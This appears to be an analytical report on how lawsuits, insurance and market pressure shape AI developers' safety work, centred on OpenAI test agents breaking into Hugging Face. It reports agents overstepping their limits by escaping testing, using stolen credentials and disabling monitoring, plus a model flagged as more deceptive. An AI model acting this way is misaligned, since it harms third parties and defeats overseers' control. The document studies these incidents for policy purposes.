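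Under Hand's formula, evidence that a model is misaligned increases the care its developer must legally take. Suppose an escape would cause $10 million of harm, and isolation that would prevent it costs $100,000. If the model normally follows instructions and has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting out by accident, the expected harm is $10,000, and the developer can reasonably skip the isolation. If the developer knows that the model looks for ways round obstacles, and the chance of escape is 10 per cent, the expected harm is $1 million and skipping the isolation is negligent.

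The two views can work together in court. Alignment research provides evidence of what a model is likely to do, and a court can then decide under negligence law what a company that knew this should have done. Klonick and Khlaaf worry that talk of misaligned machines will excuse the people who ran the test, but Bonta uses the machines' behaviour as evidence against those people.

Some of Bonta's evidence does not fit this argument well because it does not show what OpenAI knew in July. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents had disabled monitoring, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Both are more relevant to whether the danger continues, which could help the state obtain a court order.

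The better evidence of foreseeability is that OpenAI's staff had already seen the agents' first message board in late May and let a suspicious run continue on 27 June. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the warning signs, which leaves open whether someone understood the danger and went ahead or OpenAI was only careless.

The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated four days before California's suit, makes a similar argument against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The four nonprofit plaintiffs allege that the companies know their systems "do not consistently act in accordance with their intentions", which is close to the definition of misalignment. They also allege that no reliable method of controlling these systems exists. That claim could weaken their case, because a company accused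 of carelessness can reply that no reasonable precaution would have worked. The plaintiffs would then have to argue that the companies should not have built the systems at all, an argument that Weil thinks courts rarely consider.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said California seemed to be singling the company out for a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". He said most of the incidents OpenAI had found were minor, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Barmann (2026) notes in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* that Pusateri called the incidents "misalignment".

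This is a reasonable complaint about selective enforcement, since Anthropic has disclosed break-ins too, but it is a weak legal defence. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable for not carrying working radios, even though most tugs had none, because a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. If every major laboratory had recognised the problem before July, the break-in would also have been easier to foresee.

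The reply would help OpenAI more if other laboratories had suffered similar incidents despite taking reasonable care, because that would suggest that no known precaution was enough. Anthropic's incidents do not support this, because the company thinks the isolation it had planned would have prevented them.

### The victim that did not sue

Hugging Face had the most obvious claim against OpenAI, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that it would not take legal action for the time being. He wanted lawmakers to adapt the law instead, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*

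Liability deters less when victims don't sue. In the earlier example, a developer could spend $2 million on tests that would prevent $4 million of expected harm, so the tests were worth running. If only one victim in five sued and won, the tests would save the developer $0.8 million in damages, and skipping them would be cheaper. At least half the victims would have to sue and win for the tests to save the developer as much as they cost.

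Other people can sue, but they face obstacles that Hugging Face would not. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI on 29 September. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said it sued because Hugging Face had not, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST wants a court order but no damages. It must show an injury of its own, and cites the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing officials and the public. That may be enough, because California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as an injury in a doctors' association's case against an insurer in 2023.

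LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly entering a computer system without permission. Weil, quoted by eNCA, points out that OpenAI would be liable if one of its employees had broken into Hugging Face, but the law currently treats an AI agent very differently. Courts have no settled rule for when a company counts as having acted "knowingly" because its AI agent did.

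A California law in force since January 2026 partly closes this gap. A company that developed or used an AI system can no longer defend itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", which is close to what Air Canada tried. The company can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, and the plaintiff still has to prove its case. LASST, for example, has to show that someone at OpenAI had the necessary knowledge.

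Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST alleges employees either knew about the access or were wilfully blind to it, meaning they deliberately avoided finding out. To support its claims, LASST cites OpenAI's decisions to give the agents tasks they could not solve as intended and to disable their cyber guardrails. Evidence that OpenAI knew how its models responded to impossible tasks would therefore help both LASST and California.

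Neither California nor LASST relies on product liability, which, as Ramakrishnan pointed out, does not cover a company's own tests. The Raines can rely on it because their son used ChatGPT. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the experimental model as one OpenAI "released", but the company was still testing it. A release would have made it easier for victims to bring a product liability claim.

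University of Washington law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence while standards of reasonable care are still forming. In the same article, *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Anat Lior of Drexel University argues, much as Ramakrishnan does, that a court can sometimes infer fault from the event itself, such as a self-driving car running a red light. An agent using stolen credentials to enter another company's servers seems at least as clear a sign that something went wrong.

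### Changes in Europe, Britain and Illinois

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2026) explains how it helps people who cannot tell how the product that hurt them works. Once a claimant makes a plausible case, the company must disclose relevant evidence. If it refuses, or if the product obviously malfunctioned, the court can presume part of what the claimant would otherwise have to prove.

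The directive does not protect businesses, so a European company like Hugging Face could not use it. It also does not cover models that never reached the market. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have applied similar rules on evidence to a wider range of AI harms, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

English law does not treat software as a product under strict liability rules, so the victim of a similar break-in in England would probably have to claim negligence. According to the barrister's blog post, OpenAI might have a defence if it could not reasonably have known about the flaw in its software. But the warnings in May and June seem to weaken that defence. Under an older English rule on dangerous things that escape from land, a claimant must show that the type of harm was foreseeable, even if the exact way it happened was not. If courts took the same approach to AI,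 OpenAI could not avoid liability just because its agents had found an unknown flaw.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement in July 2026 on liability for AI harm in England and Wales. It concluded that AI systems cannot be liable, and that existing law can mostly deal with such harm without wholesale reform. The law firm Penningtons infers in its summary, *AI liability enters the real world*, that judges are unlikely to accept "the AI did it" as an excuse. The statement does not bind courts, although an English judge adopted the taskforce's 2019 statement on cryptocurrencies within a month of its publication.

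Illinois bill SB 3444 would have protected AI developers from liability if they met basic transparency requirements. OpenAI testified in favour of it in April 2026, then told the state senate in May that it did not support the liability shield. According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, the company said people had mistaken its silence about the shield for approval, although the bill's sponsor had called the bill OpenAI's initiative. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed a rival bill that required outside audits, and Illinois now requires them. The episode is modest evidence that developers take the threat of liability seriously, since a company would have little reason to want a shield unless it expected liability to cost it money.

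### What a few cases can show about deterrence

Settlements make deterrence hard to study. Character Technologies and Google did not disclose what they paid, so other developers cannot use their case to estimate what a similar death would cost them. Companies may also settle the claims they are most likely to lose. If so, the claims that reach judgment will make plaintiffs' chances look worse than they are.

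Researchers normally test a liability rule by comparing places that adopted it with places that did not. Few such comparisons are possible for AI, because a developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere. If California's law makes OpenAI more careful, people in Texas get the safer model too, which leaves researchers without an unaffected group for comparison.

OpenAI began rebuilding its security in July, after the break-in, but LASST did not sue over the break-in until the end of September. The lawsuits therefore did not cause those first changes, though OpenAI may have expected to be sued. Public anger and the wish to resume testing could have led it to make the same changes.

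The California case may illustrate Ramakrishnan's concern that liability discourages disclosure. Much of Bonta's evidence comes from what OpenAI published about its own agents, so he would have had less to use if the company had published less. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and heavily edited records, while OpenAI says it has cooperated. If he is right, the threat of liability may already be making the company less open with investigators.

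The suits may change what developers have to foresee, even if none reaches a verdict. Calo told AFP that OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent but later defendants could not, because proving that someone should have anticipated such an attack "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". A developer that now tests hacking agents on a shared service with an internet connection will find it hard to convince a jury that it couldn't have foreseen an escape.

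## Evidence on market incentives: insurance, customers and release decisions

A lawsuit can make a company pay only after somebody has been harmed. Customers can act earlier by refusing to buy an unsafe product, and insurers can do so by charging more to cover it. If that pressure is strong enough, AI companies will pay for much of the work on alignment even if nobody requires it.

The argument for relying on market incentives starts from the fact that a model that does what people intend is also a better product. The retailer that lost its database would pay more for an agent that fixed the fault without touching live data. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) accepts this reasoning and advises governments and charities to fund work that reduces large risks but adds little to sales. Alignment work that mainly makes models more useful is "less likely to be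 neglected", it argues, because companies already want to fund it, and public money might only replace theirs.

Some evidence fits the argument that market incentives encourage developers to make AI more reliable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that successive models have scored better on published tests of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. It also cites a survey in which about 60 per cent of business leaders had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI because they worried about errors, so a developer that reduced errors could sell more. But reliability has improved more slowly than capability, and companies have not waited for developers to fix the errors before buying more, as their spending on leading models grew by more than 300 per cent in 2025.

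### Harm that the price leaves out

Customers pay to avoid harm to themselves. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) separates accidents that hurt a product's buyers from accidents that hurt other people. In the economic models it reviews, market pressure can provide much of the protection that liability would give buyers, but far less of the protection it would give outsiders. One of the paper's examples is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits major cybercrimes. Seven months after the paper was published, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Most of them ran on a model that was not for sale, so no customer could have punished OpenAI by refusing to buy it.

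What users want can conflict with other people's safety. Guest and colleagues describe an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be as helpful as possible but not yet to avoid harm. When a tester posed as an opponent of AI, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. OpenAI never intended to release that version, but a market that rewarded only helpfulness would have favoured it.

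Guest and colleagues also describe a "dangerous valley", in which partial progress on alignment makes matters worse. Suppose a release would earn a developer $100 million and benefit its customers by another $50 million. The model would also cause $120 million of expected harm to customers and $300 million to third parties. The developer would bear the harm to customers through refunds and lost sales, but would not pay for the rest. It would therefore lose $20 million by releasing the model, so it does not release it. If alignment work then halves both harms, the developer gains $40 million from a release, but society loses $60 million. The release would do more good than harm only after a second halving.

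The hardest case for the market argument is a trait that customers value but that endangers outsiders. OpenAI named persistence at seemingly impossible tasks as one cause of the July break-in. Lambert (2026) writes in *Lessons from the hacks* that OpenAI's models have long been better than Claude for research because they pursue goals so tirelessly, and that Claude feels less dangerous partly because it is sometimes lazy. This is one experienced user's impression, but if other buyers share it, they are paying for a trait that makes a break-in more likely.

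Buyers also struggle to tell which products are safe. Trout finds that the less customers can see about a product's safety, the further companies' care tends to fall below the best level for society. Outside testers could help, and by one estimate more than 500 firms in Britain offer to check AI systems. But Trout and colleagues report that few if any are accredited by the national body, so buyers may not be able to judge the testers either.

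### How insurers responded to AI in 2026

Ordinary business insurance policies long covered harm from AI because they did not mention it. Insurers call this "silent AI", after the "silent cyber" losses that older policies turned out to cover although insurers had not priced them. According to Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, insurers want to end this coverage because they have little record of past losses to work from and AI can turn one error into thousands of claims. For example, a badly adjusted camera system on a production line can pass an entire faulty batch before anyone notices.

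In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies. Businesses buy these policies in case they injure someone or damage property. The broadest exclusion removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims "arising out of" generative AI. Rosanes (2026) explains in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that this exclusion could apply to a contractor who used AI only for a single estimate.

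Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, searched state filings up to 31 July and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions, of which 2,369 were in force. A year earlier there were none. Chubb, Travelers, AIG and two other large insurers had filed by April to use the standard wording or their own versions, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). A filing lets an insurer use the wording in a state but does not show how many customers' policies contain it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), expected the extent of its use to remain unclear at least until renewals came in.

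These exclusions do little to reward care, because a contractor who checks every AI estimate loses the same cover as one who checks none. Losing cover still gives a business a reason to avoid accidents, since it must pay for them itself, but a small firm may be unable to compensate its victims. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, Saini (2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

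The exclusions are also weak evidence that AI is uninsurable. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that specialist insurers offered to cover many of the risks that others excluded. Of the 461 combinations on which insurers had taken a public position, 53 per cent were offers of cover, 27 per cent were unclear and 20 per cent were exclusions. The researchers treat the 53 per cent as an upper limit because they relied partly on advertising.

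| Specialist cover | What it is for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | Backs a seller's guarantee that its model will keep performing well | Available since 2018 |
| Armilla | Liability for AI errors | Launched in April 2025, with a limit of $25 million since January 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Liability for failures of AI agents | Launched in July 2025, for up to $50 million |
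| Coalition | Costs of responding to deepfakes | Announced in December 2025 |
| Cowbell | Liability for AI agents at small firms | Launched in November 2026 |

Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, presents Cowbell's standalone policy as a response to gaps in ordinary policies. British insurers seem readier than American ones to add explicit AI cover. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* contrasts some British insurers with American insurers that remain focused on exclusions, and McGee (2026) reports in *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* that the insurer CFC had added AI to its intellectual property policy. But Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, reports that Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to supply underwriters with evidence about AI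 risk, thinks insurers are removing cover faster than they are adding it.

AIUC ties its insurance to a safety standard, AIUC-1. The standard has 51 requirements, including ones on sandboxes, password handling and human oversight, and outsiders must attack the system every quarter to look for weaknesses. In August the coding company Lovable became the first platform of its kind to earn the certificate (Stan, 2026, *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*). Lovable wanted to satisfy large companies' purchasing departments, so this is one of the clearer cases of customers leading a company to accept outside checks.

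AIUC's founder, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". A certifier that also insures the product has a reason to test it properly, since it may lose money if the product fails. This incentive is weaker if other insurers at Lloyd's of London, the market that provides the cover, bear most of the losses.

### How a premium can reward precautions

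Trout and colleagues, whose report AIUC led, propose a formula for pricing an AI agent:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of one failure, probability is the chance that the agent fails at a job, and exposure is the number of jobs. The next two terms adjust the price for the agent's design and the industry it works in. The accumulation term adds a charge for the risk that many customers will claim at once.

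Suppose the retailer's agent makes 1,000 repairs a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of deleting the database, and a deletion costs $500,000. The expected loss is $50,000 a year. If the insurer leaves the design and industry terms at 1, sets the accumulation term at 1.2 and keeps 20 per cent of the premium as its margin, it charges $75,000.

The retailer then gives the agent a credential that cannot delete live data. The insurer tests the new arrangement, estimates that the chance of losing the database has fallen to 1 in 50,000, and cuts the premium to $15,000. The precaution saves the retailer $60,000 a year in premiums, so it is worth buying at $20,000.

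An uninsured retailer would also have a reason to buy it, because its own expected losses would fall by $40,000. Insurance replaces an uncertain loss with a yearly premium, and an insurer with many clients can learn which precautions work. But insurance can also make clients less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. If the insurer charges $75,000 whatever the retailer does, the retailer gains nothing from the better credential. Insurers limit moral hazard by inspecting clients, making them bear part of each loss and refusing claims from those who broke the policy's conditions.

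Real discounts are smaller than the one in this example. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers offer up to 25 per cent off for excellent security, and nuclear insurers up to about 40 per cent. A 25 per cent discount on the retailer's premium would be worth $18,750, slightly less than the precaution costs. Discounts should also depend on how well a safeguard works. Trout and colleagues want underwriters to charge less for designs such as CaMeL, which separates instructions from data, than for filters.

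Cyber insurance offers some evidence that market incentives work. Insurers question clients at length about their safeguards and charge less to those with good ones. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* credits insurers with improving security at many companies. Trout and colleagues cite a German survey in which insured firms' cyber losses rose by about 70 per cent over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250 per cent. But firms that buy insurance may have been more careful to begin with, and scholars are generally sceptical that cyber insurers reduce harm.

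Better evidence comes from Texas, where the state required oil and gas producers to carry insurance, making it harder for them to escape clean-up costs through bankruptcy. The economist Judson Boomhower found that small producers' environmental records then improved substantially, and much of their production moved to larger firms with better records. The rule worked partly by driving out careless producers, which would be harder to do among a handful of AI developers.

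### Why the largest losses break the calculation

An insurer relies on its clients' losses being mostly independent. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a year. The insurer expects ten claims, and if it collects $20 million in premiums, it will run short less than once in 500 years. Now suppose all 1,000 businesses depend on the same model, which has a 1 per cent chance each year of failing for everyone. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but in a year when the model fails, the insurer owes $1 billion.

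Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of business deployments, so one model's failure could affect many insured firms at once. Leung and colleagues found no insurance product that covers such a failure. Insurers can exclude it from their policies, but then premiums give nobody a reason to prevent it.

Insurers also don't know what to charge for rare losses. If 1,000 developers each operated for a year without a disaster, the true chance of one could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent per developer per year. For a $10 billion disaster, the fair annual premium before the insurer's costs could therefore be anything from almost nothing to $30 million. A safeguard that halved the risk would earn a discount of between almost nothing and $15 million, which is too wide a range to guide spending. Past records also become outdated quickly, since the length of task that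 agents can complete has been doubling roughly every four months. Tests of current models can provide some of the missing evidence, but they may not detect the rare behaviour that causes a disaster.

Trout estimates that private insurance can cover one company for at most about $20 billion. For a $100 billion disaster, even a perfectly priced premium would reflect only the first fifth of the harm, so insurance would only partly correct for a developer's inability to pay. Existing policies also usually exclude war, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

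Trout would require leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual, an insurer they own together. Each member would then have a reason to inspect the others, because it would share their losses. Trout does not expect such an insurer to appear without a mandate. Trout and colleagues add that governments would have to bear most of the cost of the largest disasters.

### Release decisions and competitive pressure

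OpenAI shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported on 28 September 2026. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

A believer in market incentives would expect this decision, since few businesses want an agent that deceives them. The decision is also good evidence that a company will sometimes give up sales because of an alignment test. But OpenAI made it about two months after the break-in, when another incident would have brought more lawsuits and lost it customers. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the episode is not evidence that it would accept a long delay.

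Anthropic temporarily paused its riskiest evaluations and some of its reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) after finding that its own models had broken into real systems, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*. It also strengthened its sandboxes and set stricter rules for outside testers, then called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" that would let laboratories slow down together. This call suggests that Anthropic does not expect to stay slow while its rivals continue, even though its pause shows that a company can stop some work alone.

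Employees had described competitive pressure well before the break-in. When Jan Leike resigned as a leader of OpenAI's alignment work in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, under pressure to release models quickly, had cut the time for testing some of them from months to days, according to eight people familiar with its testing. These accounts make it plausible that competition left OpenAI less careful in 2026, but they concern earlier models and cannot show that competition caused the lapses in July. Lambert, who does not work at OpenAI, thinks that pressure to increase revenue will prevent OpenAI's new caution from lasting.

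Large customers can also press suppliers to be less cautious. Kahn describes how Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the military wanted permission for "any lawful purpose". The government then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which Anthropic said threatened billions of dollars of business. A federal judge ruled that the government had acted unlawfully. The dispute concerned permitted uses rather than how well a model follows instructions, but it shows that a supplier can lose a buyer by restricting how its model is used.

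### The dispute over slowing down together

A calculation shows why a company might not delay a release alone. Suppose two developers could each spend three months on extra safety work that would save each of them $250 million in later losses. If both wait, the delay costs each developer $100 million. If only one waits, it loses $600 million because customers move to its rival, which gains $500 million. Each developer would be $150 million better off if both waited than if neither did. But each earns more by releasing without delay, whatever the other does, so neither waits.

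An agreement would solve this problem, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals because companies can also use them to raise prices or withhold better products. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Similar public statements are weaker evidence of an agreement than a private promise would be, and the plaintiffs have not yet proved that the companies agreed on anything.

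Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November, most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could specify which safety discussions are lawful without also protecting agreements on prices.

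The suit is also some evidence against the claim that customers want caution, since the customers who brought it were objecting to a slowdown. They may not represent other subscribers, but people who use a chatbot for ordinary work lose out when a better model is delayed, while most of the benefit of preventing a break-in goes to other people.

### Separating customers' influence from other pressures

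| Decision | Most direct cause | Role of customers or investors |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers exclude AI | Fear of claims they had not priced | Small |
| Lovable obtains AIUC-1 certification | Requirements of corporate buyers | Large |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Its own alignment tests | Possible, but mixed with lawsuits and public criticism |
| Anthropic pauses some training | Its discovery of its own incidents | Possible, but staff acted on the incidents themselves |

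Researchers can sometimes estimate investors' reactions to news with an event study, which compares how a company's shares moved after the news with how they would normally have moved, given the movement of the whole market. Huseyin Cavusoglu, Birendra Mishra and Srinivasan Raghunathan used this method in 2004 and found that companies lost an average of 2.1 per cent of their market value within two days of announcing a security breach. At that rate, a company worth $100 billion would lose $2.1 billion, far more than most sandboxes cost.

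Even an accurate estimate of this kind cannot isolate the influence of customers, because a share price reflects everything investors expect to follow from an incident, including fines, lawsuits and new laws as well as lost sales. The method also does not work for companies whose shares do not trade publicly.

A fall in a company's share price after an AI error can be hard to interpret. On 8 February 2023, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by nearly 8 per cent, wiping about $100 billion off its value, after Reuters pointed out a factual error in an advertisement for Google's chatbot, Bard. But Microsoft had announced a chatbot for its Bing search engine the day before, so investors may have worried less about the error than about Google falling behind. Managers who interpreted the fall that way would have released their next product sooner.

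Data on customers can give a clearer answer if an incident affects only some of them. In 2018, Ramkumar Janakiraman, Joon Ho Lim and Rishika Rishika compared a retailer's customers whose data had leaked with those whose data had not. The affected customers spent less and moved some of their shopping to parts of the business that the breach had not affected. The Hugging Face break-in doesn't allow such a comparison, because all of OpenAI's customers could read the same news and none had lost data in a way that set them apart.

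Researchers could instead follow one company's models through several releases and compare faults that customers notice, such as deleted files, with faults that mostly hurt strangers, such as attacks on outside systems. If customers are the main influence on the company, the first kind should become rarer sooner. If lawsuits and regulators matter more, the second kind should also become rarer, especially after new cases or laws. The faults would have to be about equally hard to find and fix, since developers may remove the visible ones first because they are easier to find.
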